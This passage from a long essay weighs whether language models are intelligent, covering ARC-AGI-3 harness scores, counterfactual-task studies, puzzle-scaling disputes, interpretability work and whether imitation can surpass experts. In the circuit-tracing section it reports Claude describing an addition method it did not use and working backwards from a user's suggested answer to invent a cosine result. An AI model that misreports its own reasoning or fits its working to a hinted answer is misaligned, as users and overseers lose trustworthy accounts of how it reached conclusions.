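The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter lets the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it grows long. OpenAI designed both features for its own models, and argued in July that they tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard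 had got past the first.

Astra's results at different settings suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5 percent with a little reasoning to 62.7 percent with the maximum, though oddly it was 35.2 percent with reasoning set to "none". With the adapter, the score was at least 96.7 percent at every setting. At maximum effort, changing only the harness raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent. The 99.9 percent came from the slightly lower "high" setting.

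The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human players, who keep their thoughts between moves. Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

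For Chollet's definition, the number of actions matters more than either score. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to have to explore much more than people do. Astra's notes also look much more like working out rules than recalling an answer. They use a compact notation that it invented, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms.

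An action count measures only experience within the game. It leaves out money and energy, and people still use far less of both. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a human brain's work costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. The count also leaves out everything the model learned before the first move. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train the model on them, which would raise its prior knowledge in Chollet's formula without adding to its action count. Hidden games prevent a model from memorising the solutions, but they don't remove this advantage.

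### Learning within a prompt

Astra's performance helps answer the continual-learning objection. Its parameters did not change while it played, but it began each game without knowing the rules and was using them efficiently by the end, which is learning by Chollet's own definition. A model that reads this year's treatment guideline in its prompt and applies it correctly to an unusual patient has learned in the same sense.

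The obvious difficulty is that the learning ends with the conversation, though notes can extend it. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a report by a company that sells tools for building AI agents, describes giving notes written by GPT-5.6 to Gemini-Flash, a smaller Google model. The smaller model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42, and it used a third as many tokens per game. But if the notes cover the same games, they work like a walkthrough. The result would then show that a model can use a record of somebody else's learning, which is useful to a business but is little evidence of how quickly the model learns by itself. Agno also warns that all its scores come from the public games, and that the private ones are harder and different in kind. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 96 on the public games in Agno's software without any earlier notes, which gives some idea of how much the choice of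 games and software matters.

A new employee in an endocrinology clinic keeps notes too, but she also gets better at noticing which patients are about to become seriously ill, and would struggle to write down how she does it. A short game can't show whether a model with a long enough memory could improve in the same way. Researchers could test this by putting a system into an unfamiliar job for six months, letting it keep notes without restriction, and comparing its improvement with that of a human beginner. Bouchard's hundred-game match is a smaller version of the same experiment.

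### What people start with

A second reply is that models do need far more training than people, but people had theirs in advance. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and culture then supplied schools and textbooks that condense the work of many generations. If all of this counts as experience, human learning no longer looks so efficient.

Chollet's formula already accounts for inherited knowledge, and he rejected the idea of the mind as a blank slate. His test tries to compare people and machines fairly by using only knowledge that both can be expected to have. The reply still works against simple comparisons of practice time. It is weaker as a complete defence, because evolution could not have taught anyone tax law or StarCraft and at most gave people the ability to learn them quickly.

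People do learn tax law from their culture, but from far less text than a language model uses. Someone who read for eight hours every day at 250 words a minute would read about 440 million words in ten years. The largest Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words, which is some 3,400 times as many. The model learned chemistry, law and several languages from that text, while the reader might be learning a single profession, so the gap for each skill is smaller than that ratio suggests, though probably still large.

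The comparison also depends on what experience we count. If we treat a model's training as its evolution and count only from the first move of a new game, Astra learns with about half as many actions as the median successful player. If we also count its training, the human is far ahead. Both methods are defensible, but it is inconsistent to leave out a person's evolution while counting all of a model's training. A reasonable compromise is to leave out training that builds a general ability to learn and count training on the skill in question. But nobody knows how to separate the two in a language model, which acquires the general ability and the specific skill from the same text.

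### What a user needs

Patients don't usually ask how many years their doctor took to qualify. Similarly, a hospital that can buy correct diagnoses may not care whether the model needed a thousand textbooks or a billion to learn medicine, especially since a company can train it once and run many copies.

It also seems that a system can stay intelligent after it stops learning. A doctor who lost the ability to form new memories could still reason well about the patient in front of her. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) explicitly separates being intelligent from learning. It measures efficiency by the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates. A deployed system that no longer learns gains nothing, so its current efficiency is zero, but it keeps what it has already acquired. By that account, a frozen expert can have a good deal of intelligence even though it can't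 currently gain more.

Chollet accepts part of this reply. He calls performance on a specific task a perfectly appropriate measure when that task, as specified, is all anyone wants from the system. It is a poor measure when the system must handle situations its makers did not plan for. A clinic needs a system that can do familiar tasks and also handle unplanned situations. Most of its patients have familiar diseases, but guidelines change, new drugs cause new side effects, and occasionally a new disease appears. A company can deal with much of this by retraining the model every few months. The model and the company then adapt together, so it is reasonable to ask how much of the learning belongs to the model. Patients have little reason to mind unless an update comes too late.

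The amount of past training matters less to a user than how well the system will handle the next change in a field. The distinction between skill and intelligence will have little practical importance if simulated experts remain good for years without further training, or if developers can update them cheaply, but users will care about it a great deal if the experts fail whenever a field changes.

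### After the test

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on the day of Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. It had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Its reasons were that the test's games have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and definite goals, and that the same action always has the same effect. Real work is much messier. A patient may forget to mention her steroid tablets, and a treatment that cured the last patient may do nothing for this one.

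These are good reasons to deny that the test establishes AGI, and they also support an older criticism of Chollet's approach. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition built so tightly around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. If it was fair to discount Astra's success for that reason, it was equally fair to discount the near-zero scores in March. People who cited those scores as evidence that language models lacked general intelligence should now count the new scores as evidence that they have it.

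The view's defenders also cannot use Chollet's explanation of why earlier successes, such as chess, did not count. He said people had mistaken skill at a task for the ability to acquire skills. ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to measure that ability, and its designers chose action efficiency as its measure because they expected it to separate people from machines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who praised the model both for solving new environments and for how efficiently it learned to solve them.

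Chollet's definition can still be defended after this, because it covers any skill a person can acquire and the games cover a small part of that range. It was often accompanied by the claim that systems built on language models cannot learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently. That claim is now false for short, closed games, but remains plausible for work that takes months and has no clear winning state. To keep the view testable, its defenders would have to say in advance what performance in such work would satisfy them. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and self-improvement, but most people have never made a major innovation or redesigned their own minds. A system could fail both tests and still meet ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, which requires only that it can acquire the skills humans can, as fast as they do.

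## Do models work through the reasoning or reproduce its surface?

A simulated consultant's note reads as though someone had worked through the case. The model may have produced it by doing the work it describes, or by drawing on what it has learned about how such work is written up and which answers usually follow. According to psychologism, whether the system is intelligent depends on which of these happened. The difference also matters to people who care only about competence, because the two processes should lead to different behaviour.

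If a model only reproduces the surface of reasoning, it should do much worse when someone alters a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong, even if the new version is no harder. Inside the model, researchers should find links from the wording of the question to the wording of the answer, with nothing that corresponds to the steps in between. If the model works through the problem, its skill should carry over to the altered version. Researchers should also find the intermediate results in its internal activity, and changing one of them should change the answer to match.

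### Familiar problems with altered rules

In ordinary arithmetic, 27 plus 35 is 62. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8 and so carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 63. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, but someone who has only memorised ordinary sums will answer 62 both times.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a thousand two-digit addition problems in each of five bases, with a prompt to think step by step. GPT-4 got 98.2 percent right in base 10 and 38.6 percent in base 9. It gave the correct next number in base 9 90 percent of the time, so misunderstanding the instruction explains little of the drop.

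The researchers altered ten other tasks similarly. When they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a four-move opening was legal fell from 87.8 to 53.6 percent, barely better than guessing, though it always identified the new starting squares correctly. Its accuracy in predicting a program's output fell from 73.5 to 24.8 percent in an invented version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. Its accuracy fell less, from 98.8 to 82.7 percent, on logical deductions from premises that contradict common sense.

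GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. One would expect this if it relied on remembered examples. The way models divide numbers into tokens doesn't explain the pattern. Millière and Buckner point out that GPT-3 treated 940 as one token but split 941 into "9" and "41", which must make arithmetic awkward. But the digits are split the same way whatever base the user has in mind.

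The main criticism is that people would also do worse in base 9. Wu and colleagues replied that people would reach the right answers given enough time, which is plausible, but they tested no people. A better reason for caution is their own finding that GPT-4's score rose to 88.4 percent in base 9 and 99.9 percent in base 8 when the prompt included 16 worked examples. There are more than 5,000 possible two-digit sums in base 9, so the model can't have copied its answers from the examples. It must have had a more general method of addition that the examples helped it apply. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

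Their figures describe models from early 2023. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the rules of games that came with no instructions, so it is no longer plausible that the best systems are generally unable to follow unfamiliar rules. They could still be somewhat less accurate with uncommon rules than with common ones.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku incorrectly and also write incorrect ones. An examiner can therefore learn a lot from a few well-chosen questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of questions a keystone if no one with a plausible human misunderstanding of the concept could answer them all correctly. But a model might misunderstand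 the concept in a way no person does, and so answer every keystone question correctly yet still misapply the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to use the concepts whose definitions they had got right. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce the rhymes when asked to use it, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

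Overall, the models got about 40 percent of the tasks wrong when they had to produce or edit an example. When they only had to say whether an example fitted the concept, they got about 28 percent wrong, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

The researchers also asked each model to judge its own examples. GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency, where 1 is again no better than chance. Two models trained by reward to reason at length, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored only 0.03 and 0.04. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 was no better at producing examples than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant from the same company, and it was worse at editing them.

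The comparison with people is again the weak point. Mancoridis and colleagues reviewed the models' mistakes and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make them, but they did not give the tasks to a human control group. Most teachers have met students who can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one in a table of payoffs. To answer a related objection, the researchers added correct uses of the concept to the keystone and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Adding these uses made only a modest difference. But ten out of ten is a strict standard. Someone who is right 95 percent of the time will meet it only about 60 percent of the time.

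The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its failure rates may be well out of date. The argument about examinations doesn't depend on those rates. Before using a human examination on a model, testers have to check that models which answer the keystone questions correctly also apply the concept correctly.

### Puzzles that grow longer

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple noted in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that people did better on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, but language models did worse. One possible reason is that the models had seen more of the older questions in training, which outsiders can seldom check. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that claims of reasoning are unscientific while the training data remains private, because a supposedly new result may already be in the data, reworded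 or in another language. This problem is serious for a single celebrated discovery, but less so for puzzles that a tester can make harder at will.

Shojaee and colleagues therefore used four such puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed to reason at length, solved five disks almost every time but began to fail at eight. In every puzzle, all the reasoning models' success rates fell to nearly zero beyond some size. As the puzzles neared that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room left. Supplying a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

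In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Claude failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so Apple's team had marked models as failing on puzzles that can't be solved. Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't list all the moves for more than 12 disks. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there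 were few trials.

The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, but the three-pair puzzle has a solution. The length limit doesn't explain why models failed at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models chose to stop early, as one had stated in its output. A later experiment in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens and cut off no answers, so length was not the main constraint there. The 15-disk program is also poor evidence of reasoning, because it is a standard textbook programming exercise that a model could have memorized.

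Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, continuing from the position already reached, which kept each answer short. The model still failed at around eight disks. When two copies took turns, they struggled even with four disks, often making legal moves back and forth indefinitely.

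On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It also easily solved the puzzles with a boat for two, including the puzzle size that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat with room to spare lets the solver repeat a simple pattern for any number of pairs, while a boat with barely enough room leaves very few routes to the solution. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

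Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning. If a model makes each move correctly 99.5 percent of the time and never repairs a mistake, it will solve the puzzle about 86 percent of the time with five disks, 28 percent with eight and less than 1 percent with ten. A person who fully understood the puzzle might also slip somewhere in the 1,023 moves that ten disks require. Such slips would explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference, since the models probably knew it already and failed in carrying it out. But a constant error rate would not explain why Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and went wrong before the fiftieth with 12, because the first mistake would come at about the same point, on average, in both puzzles.

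The dispute shows that the reasoning models of 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, but it does not show that they had no procedure. We also can't infer from their failures how the models of 2026 would perform, especially since one of those failures had already disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In practice, an assistant that can run its own program doesn't have to list the moves, but few clinical problems can be solved with a textbook program.

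### A board inside the model

All these tests infer what happens inside a model from its answers, but researchers can also look for the intermediate steps directly. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of the board game Othello, each just a list of squares in the order players used them. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to continue games with moves that were almost always legal. This held even for games with an opening move that the researchers had removed from the training records, so the model can't just have memorized whole games.

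The researchers then trained a second, smaller network to predict from Othello-GPT's internal activity alone whether each square was empty or held a black or a white disc. The smaller network was usually correct. But Othello-GPT may not use this information to choose moves, so Li and colleagues also altered the activity as if one disc had changed colour. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

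This is good evidence that training on sequences alone can produce a working model of the thing the sequences describe, but it is limited evidence about medicine, because Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the model saw millions of games. Othello-GPT may also track the board less elegantly than the result suggests. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 analysis on LessWrong, found signs that it combines many separate rules, each for a small part of the board.

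Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on part of the addition table for a "clock" with 113 numbers, where the count returns to zero after 112. At first the network got the training sums right and most others wrong, as expected if it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, it fairly suddenly began to get the other sums right too. The researchers found that it was treating the numbers as rotations around a circle. The network had switched from recalling answers to calculating them, and its score on the training sums would not have revealed the change.

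### Tracing an answer in Claude

Large models are much harder to analyse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method called circuit tracing. They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they mapped which features strengthened which others in producing the answer. They then tested the map by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

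In one prompt, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had stored only a link between Dallas and Austin, the replacement should not have produced California's capital. But the map also showed a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

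When Claude added 36 and 59, it ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the answer was in the low nineties, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. Claude had presumably memorised the last-digit rule, much as children do, but it could use the rule in any sum with those endings. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, rather than the method it had used.

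Claude could still have calculated the answer even though its account of the method is false. It learned to add through training on the answers and learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and nothing forced the two to agree. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer, which is also a reason not to treat the "voices" in a reasoning model's working as a transcript of its internal activity.

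The researchers also traced how Claude handled a diagnosis. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain under the right ribs and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked Claude to name one other symptom to check for. Claude suggested disturbed vision. Neither the question nor the answer named pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active inside the model before it answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested poor appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. So the diagnosis affected which symptom Claude chose, as it would with a doctor.

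The trace showed Claude taking the square root of 0.64 and multiplying it by five. But when a user asked for a similar calculation with the cosine of 23,423 and mentioned having got 4, Claude worked backwards from the 4 to find a cosine that would give that answer. Its written working looked ordinary in both cases.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also relies on a substitute that only approximates the real model, and the published cases are among the clearest. These cases show that a commercial language model sometimes takes intermediate steps, but they don't show how often.

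### Whether "reasoning" is the right word

Some critics would accept all these results and still object to the word "reasoning". Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, observes that most definitions describe reasoning as thinking logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. A language model is a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token using only the text in its context window. Training fits those probabilities to existing text, and nothing in the process enforces logic. Højer therefore prefers the statistical term "inference".

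Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model's output follows logic. The first is how much the model's output probabilities change when someone rewrites a prompt without changing its logic, for example by listing the potassium result before the sodium result. If this lowers the probability of "Addison's" as the next word from 0.92 to 0.85 and raises the probability of one other word by the same amount, the change, measured as total variation distance, is 0.07. The second measure applies when a conclusion strictly follows from the prompt, and is the difference between 1 and the model's probability for that conclusion. A perfectly logical system would score zero on both.

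These measures would be useful whatever the process is called, but the argument about Markov kernels does not settle whether models reason. A computer running a program that checks mathematical proofs also has a finite memory, and its next state depends only on its present one. Describing a model as a Markov kernel doesn't specify what happens between input and output, where circuit tracers found a representation of Texas. It also matters little that training does not enforce logic. Nanda's network learned to use rotations around a circle because they gave the right sums, although nothing required it to use them.

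People don't meet the strict standard either. Højer takes the requirement that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They showed that people make different choices about a public health programme when the same outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved.

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, uses a much lower standard. A system reasons if it regularly makes fairly good inferences across most of the subjects people reason about, without relying on memory alone. Rothschild argues that even a model that answered by copying a passage would first have to choose the right one, which is itself a difficult inference unless the question and its answer appear together in the training text. That cannot be the usual case, because there is not enough text in the world.

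Language models clearly meet this standard, but so might a system with a very large number of narrow rules. We can therefore say that language models reason in Rothschild's sense and still not know how far to trust them. The word "reason" misleads mainly when people conclude that a model will get the next case right because it reasons, or wrong because it doesn't really reason.

### Procedures for some tasks and shortcuts for others

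The evidence best fits an intermediate answer, in which the same model has real procedures for some tasks and shallow rules for others, and sometimes uses both on the same question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude reached Austin both by identifying Texas first and by associating Dallas directly with Austin. It calculated a square root but made up a cosine. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve a river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs but had trouble with five pairs and a smaller boat.

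Training gives some reason to expect a mix of memorized answers, general methods and crude rules, because it reinforces whatever lowers the model's error. Memory is enough for a fact that appears constantly, such as the capital of France. Two-digit sums appear in too many combinations to be worth storing separately, so a general method takes less of the model's capacity. A crude rule may be enough for rare problems, since they hardly affect the average error. Training by reward probably extends the general methods, but mostly to work whose answers can be checked automatically.

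A language model may reason its way to one diagnosis and recall another, so its success at one task is weaker evidence about related tasks than a person's success would be. A clerk who can add in base 10 can learn base 9 in an afternoon, and an endocrinologist who recognises Addison's disease can be expected to know what happens when a patient suddenly stops taking steroid tablets. These expectations come from long experience of how human abilities go together. For a model, researchers have to establish separately whether success at one task predicts success at another.

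A strong record on the usual tasks is still a reason for optimism, because in Wu and colleagues' experiments the models that did best on those tasks generally also did best on the altered ones. To look for similar failures, a hospital could change the details of common cases and also test the model on treatment plans with many steps, where one mistake spoils the result.

The indistinguishability objection applies only to a system that simulates all experts well enough, and a model's success at simulating an endocrinologist is only weak evidence that it would succeed at simulating a tax lawyer.

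## Can a system trained to imitate experts surpass them?

A faithful copy of an endocrinologist makes the endocrinologist's mistakes, but a model trained to imitate experts may not be limited to their ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in the 2023 LessWrong post "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it.

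His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The list's author could multiply 89 by 97 and write "8,633, 89, 97". A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, any computer can multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on existing machines. In a milder case, a consultant writing medical notes copies the cortisol result from the laboratory's report, while a model has to predict it from the symptoms. A model that always predicted it correctly would know more about the patient than the consultant did before the result came back.

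Several commenters objected that the difficulty of a task does not show what a model learns from it. Training would favour a model that could factorise enormous numbers, but a network of realistic size may be unable to do it, and Yudkowsky did not expect GPT to manage large primes. One commenter pointed out that when GPT was asked to compute a hash (a scrambled code derived from a word by a fixed rule), it produced a string with the right length and kind of characters that was otherwise nonsense. Another noted that human brains also predict what their senses will report. Doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the whole internet, but brains do it imperfectly and reach only human intelligence.

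Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to refute only the claim that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the text. He seems right about that, but his argument gives no reason to expect that a particular model will come anywhere near the level of intelligence shown in the text.

### Five ways to beat a source

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, used a small mathematical model to work out when an imitator would do better than the people it imitates. A question is a list of features q, each equal to 1 or −1, and the correct answer adds them up after multiplying each by a weight w that nobody knows at the start:

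answer = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₚqₚ

People observe the true answers to some questions and estimate the weights from them. They then write down questions and answers, which are all the computer learns from. If there is only one person, and they write everything down without error, the computer ends up with exactly that person's beliefs. If the person leaves things out, the computer generally does worse. So the computer can't surpass the person in this simplest case, but Cunningham found five ways it could do so in other cases.

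A system trained to imitate experts can surpass them by averaging their answers. People answer the same question differently on different days, and the average avoids many of their random slips. The system can also combine their specialities. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer will sound like an ichthyologist on fish and an endocrinologist on hormones, though no single writer was both. Predicting the usual answer fails on subjects where most of the writing comes from the least knowledgeable people. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 for the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed them as if they were facts.

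Interpolation combines what different people know. For example, a patient's blood pressure might be 150 without treatment. One doctor has seen drug A bring it down to 140, another has seen drug B bring it down to 135, and neither knows the other's drug. A computer with both doctors' notes can subtract 10 and 15 from 150 and predict 125 for a patient who takes both drugs. Neither doctor could have predicted this, but it is correct only if the two effects can simply be added together. Cunningham's equation assumes they can, but the effects of real drugs often don't combine that way.

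The computer may also start with better assumptions, or priors, about the kind of pattern to expect. A model trained on centuries of astronomical records might learn a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham pointed out that the user might then have to ask in the right way. The natural continuation of "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?" is the answer an astronomer would give, while the natural continuation of "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" is a report of what happened. Asking a model to simulate an astronomer is much like using the first prompt, so it could hide what the model knows that astronomers don't.

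The last mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive paragraph without being able to write one or say what makes it persuasive. A model that has learned their judgments can search for text they would rate highly. In one experiment that Cunningham cites, a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70 percent of the time. It's unclear whether the human writers were trying to do what the raters wanted, so the comparison may be unfair.

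Cunningham thought that removing noise and combining specialisms could easily make an imitator better than the best single person over a range of questions. To beat the best person on each question, it would need interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In 2023 he could not find a clear example of a question that a language model could reliably answer but no human could. But even outperforming the best single person over a range of questions matters for AGI, which requires a breadth of ability that no single person has.

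### A hundred and one doctors

Removing noise can improve accuracy greatly. If 101 doctors each have a 60 percent chance of correctly saying whether a patient has Addison's disease, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. On average about 61 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct doctors falls at least about two standard deviations below average. With 11 doctors, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time.

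This depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent. If all 101 doctors learned from a textbook that is wrong about a quarter of cases, and each is right 80 percent of the time on the rest, each doctor's overall accuracy is still 60 percent. But the majority is now right only about 75 percent of the time, because all the doctors repeat the textbook's mistakes. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each doctor is right 90 percent of the time on the easy half of cases and 30 percent of the time on the misleading half, individual accuracy is again 60 percent. The majority gets almost every easy case right and almost every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy is about 50 percent.

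Medicine has plenty of shared errors. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, though a bacterium causes a large share of them. A model that perfectly averaged the medical writing of 1980 would have been more consistent than any doctor, but it would still have blamed ulcers on stress and acid.

### Better chess from weak players

The way a language model picks tokens can have the same effect as a vote. A perfect imitator of the 101 doctors would give the right answer a probability of 60 percent, so if it sampled from its probabilities, it would be right 60 percent of the time. More generally, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every source answers every question equally often, a model that samples from the probabilities it has learned gets the average score of its sources, and therefore can't beat the best of them.

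Developers can change this with a setting called temperature, T. The sampling program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. If there are only two possible answers and one has a probability of 60 percent, lowering T to 0.5 raises that probability to 69 percent, and lowering it to 0.2 raises it to 88 percent. When T is close to zero, the program almost always picks the most probable answer, which is the one a vote would choose.

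Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on move lists from Lichess games, without giving them a board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others on games by players rated up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three of its settings, to establish the model's own rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

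Much of the improvement seems to come from avoiding blunders. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from a typical position by only about 2 percentage points, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the sensible move is often still the most common one.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They supported this by finding that players' moves in the same position varied less in the games with the higher rating limit. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three sets of games, and they could measure variety only in common positions, mostly near the start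 and end of a game. The results are also modest as chess, since the model trained on the weakest players would still lose more games than it won against Stockfish at the lowest setting they used. Zhang and colleagues warned that their work shows that a model can remove errors but gives no evidence that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested the idea on facts. They invented a world of people and places and generated paragraphs about it from 100 simulated writers. Each writer knew 20 percent of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. After training on these paragraphs, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, got over 80 percent of the facts right, as long as it always gave its most probable answer. This is possible because about 20 writers agree on each true answer,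 while the other 80 give many different false ones.

If the writers share their misconceptions, the model has to rely on specialisation instead. Abreu and colleagues found that the model could still be very accurate when there were enough writers and they wrote mainly about what they knew, even if each knew only a small part of the whole. A collection of specialist journals comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the internet overall is much further from doing so.

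### What finished text leaves out

None of these mechanisms supplies knowledge that experts don't write down. *Process vs. Product*, a 2023 essay, argued that training text mostly contains finished work and omits the process that produced it. A model can read every Sherlock Holmes story without learning how Conan Doyle devised the plots. Schools teach long multiplication by showing children the steps, but a model mostly sees problems with their answers. In ten attempts, GPT-4 never correctly multiplied 3,523 by 5,573. Expert writing has the same gap, since a consultant's note may give the diagnosis without mentioning other diseases the consultant considered and rejected.

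The omission is only partial. Textbooks contain worked solutions, and people argue problems through on forums. The essay itself describes a Google tool trained on the successive edits that programmers made to their code. Given an empty file, the tool wrote a working skeleton and then added functions one at a time, much as a programmer would. But the edits didn't record what a programmer thought during a five-minute pause, and the tool could learn only as much skill as they contained.

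*Process vs. Product* concluded that language models were a side track on the way to human-level intelligence. It conceded that later models might talk themselves through long problems, but doubted they could do so without training on the process for each kind of task. The objection to imitation was sound, and it applied to the GPT-4 of 2023. It applies less to models trained by reward, because they can find a process by trial and error. Kim and colleagues' small base models, for example, learned to question their own working this way.

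### Learning from results

The Go program AlphaGo is a simple example of the change from imitation to reward. DeepMind first trained part of it on 30 million moves by human experts, until it predicted the experts' next move 57 percent of the time. AlphaGo then played thousands of games against versions of itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to victory. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and eventually beat the original. Cunningham did not count such self-play as imitation, because the program receives the result of each game directly.

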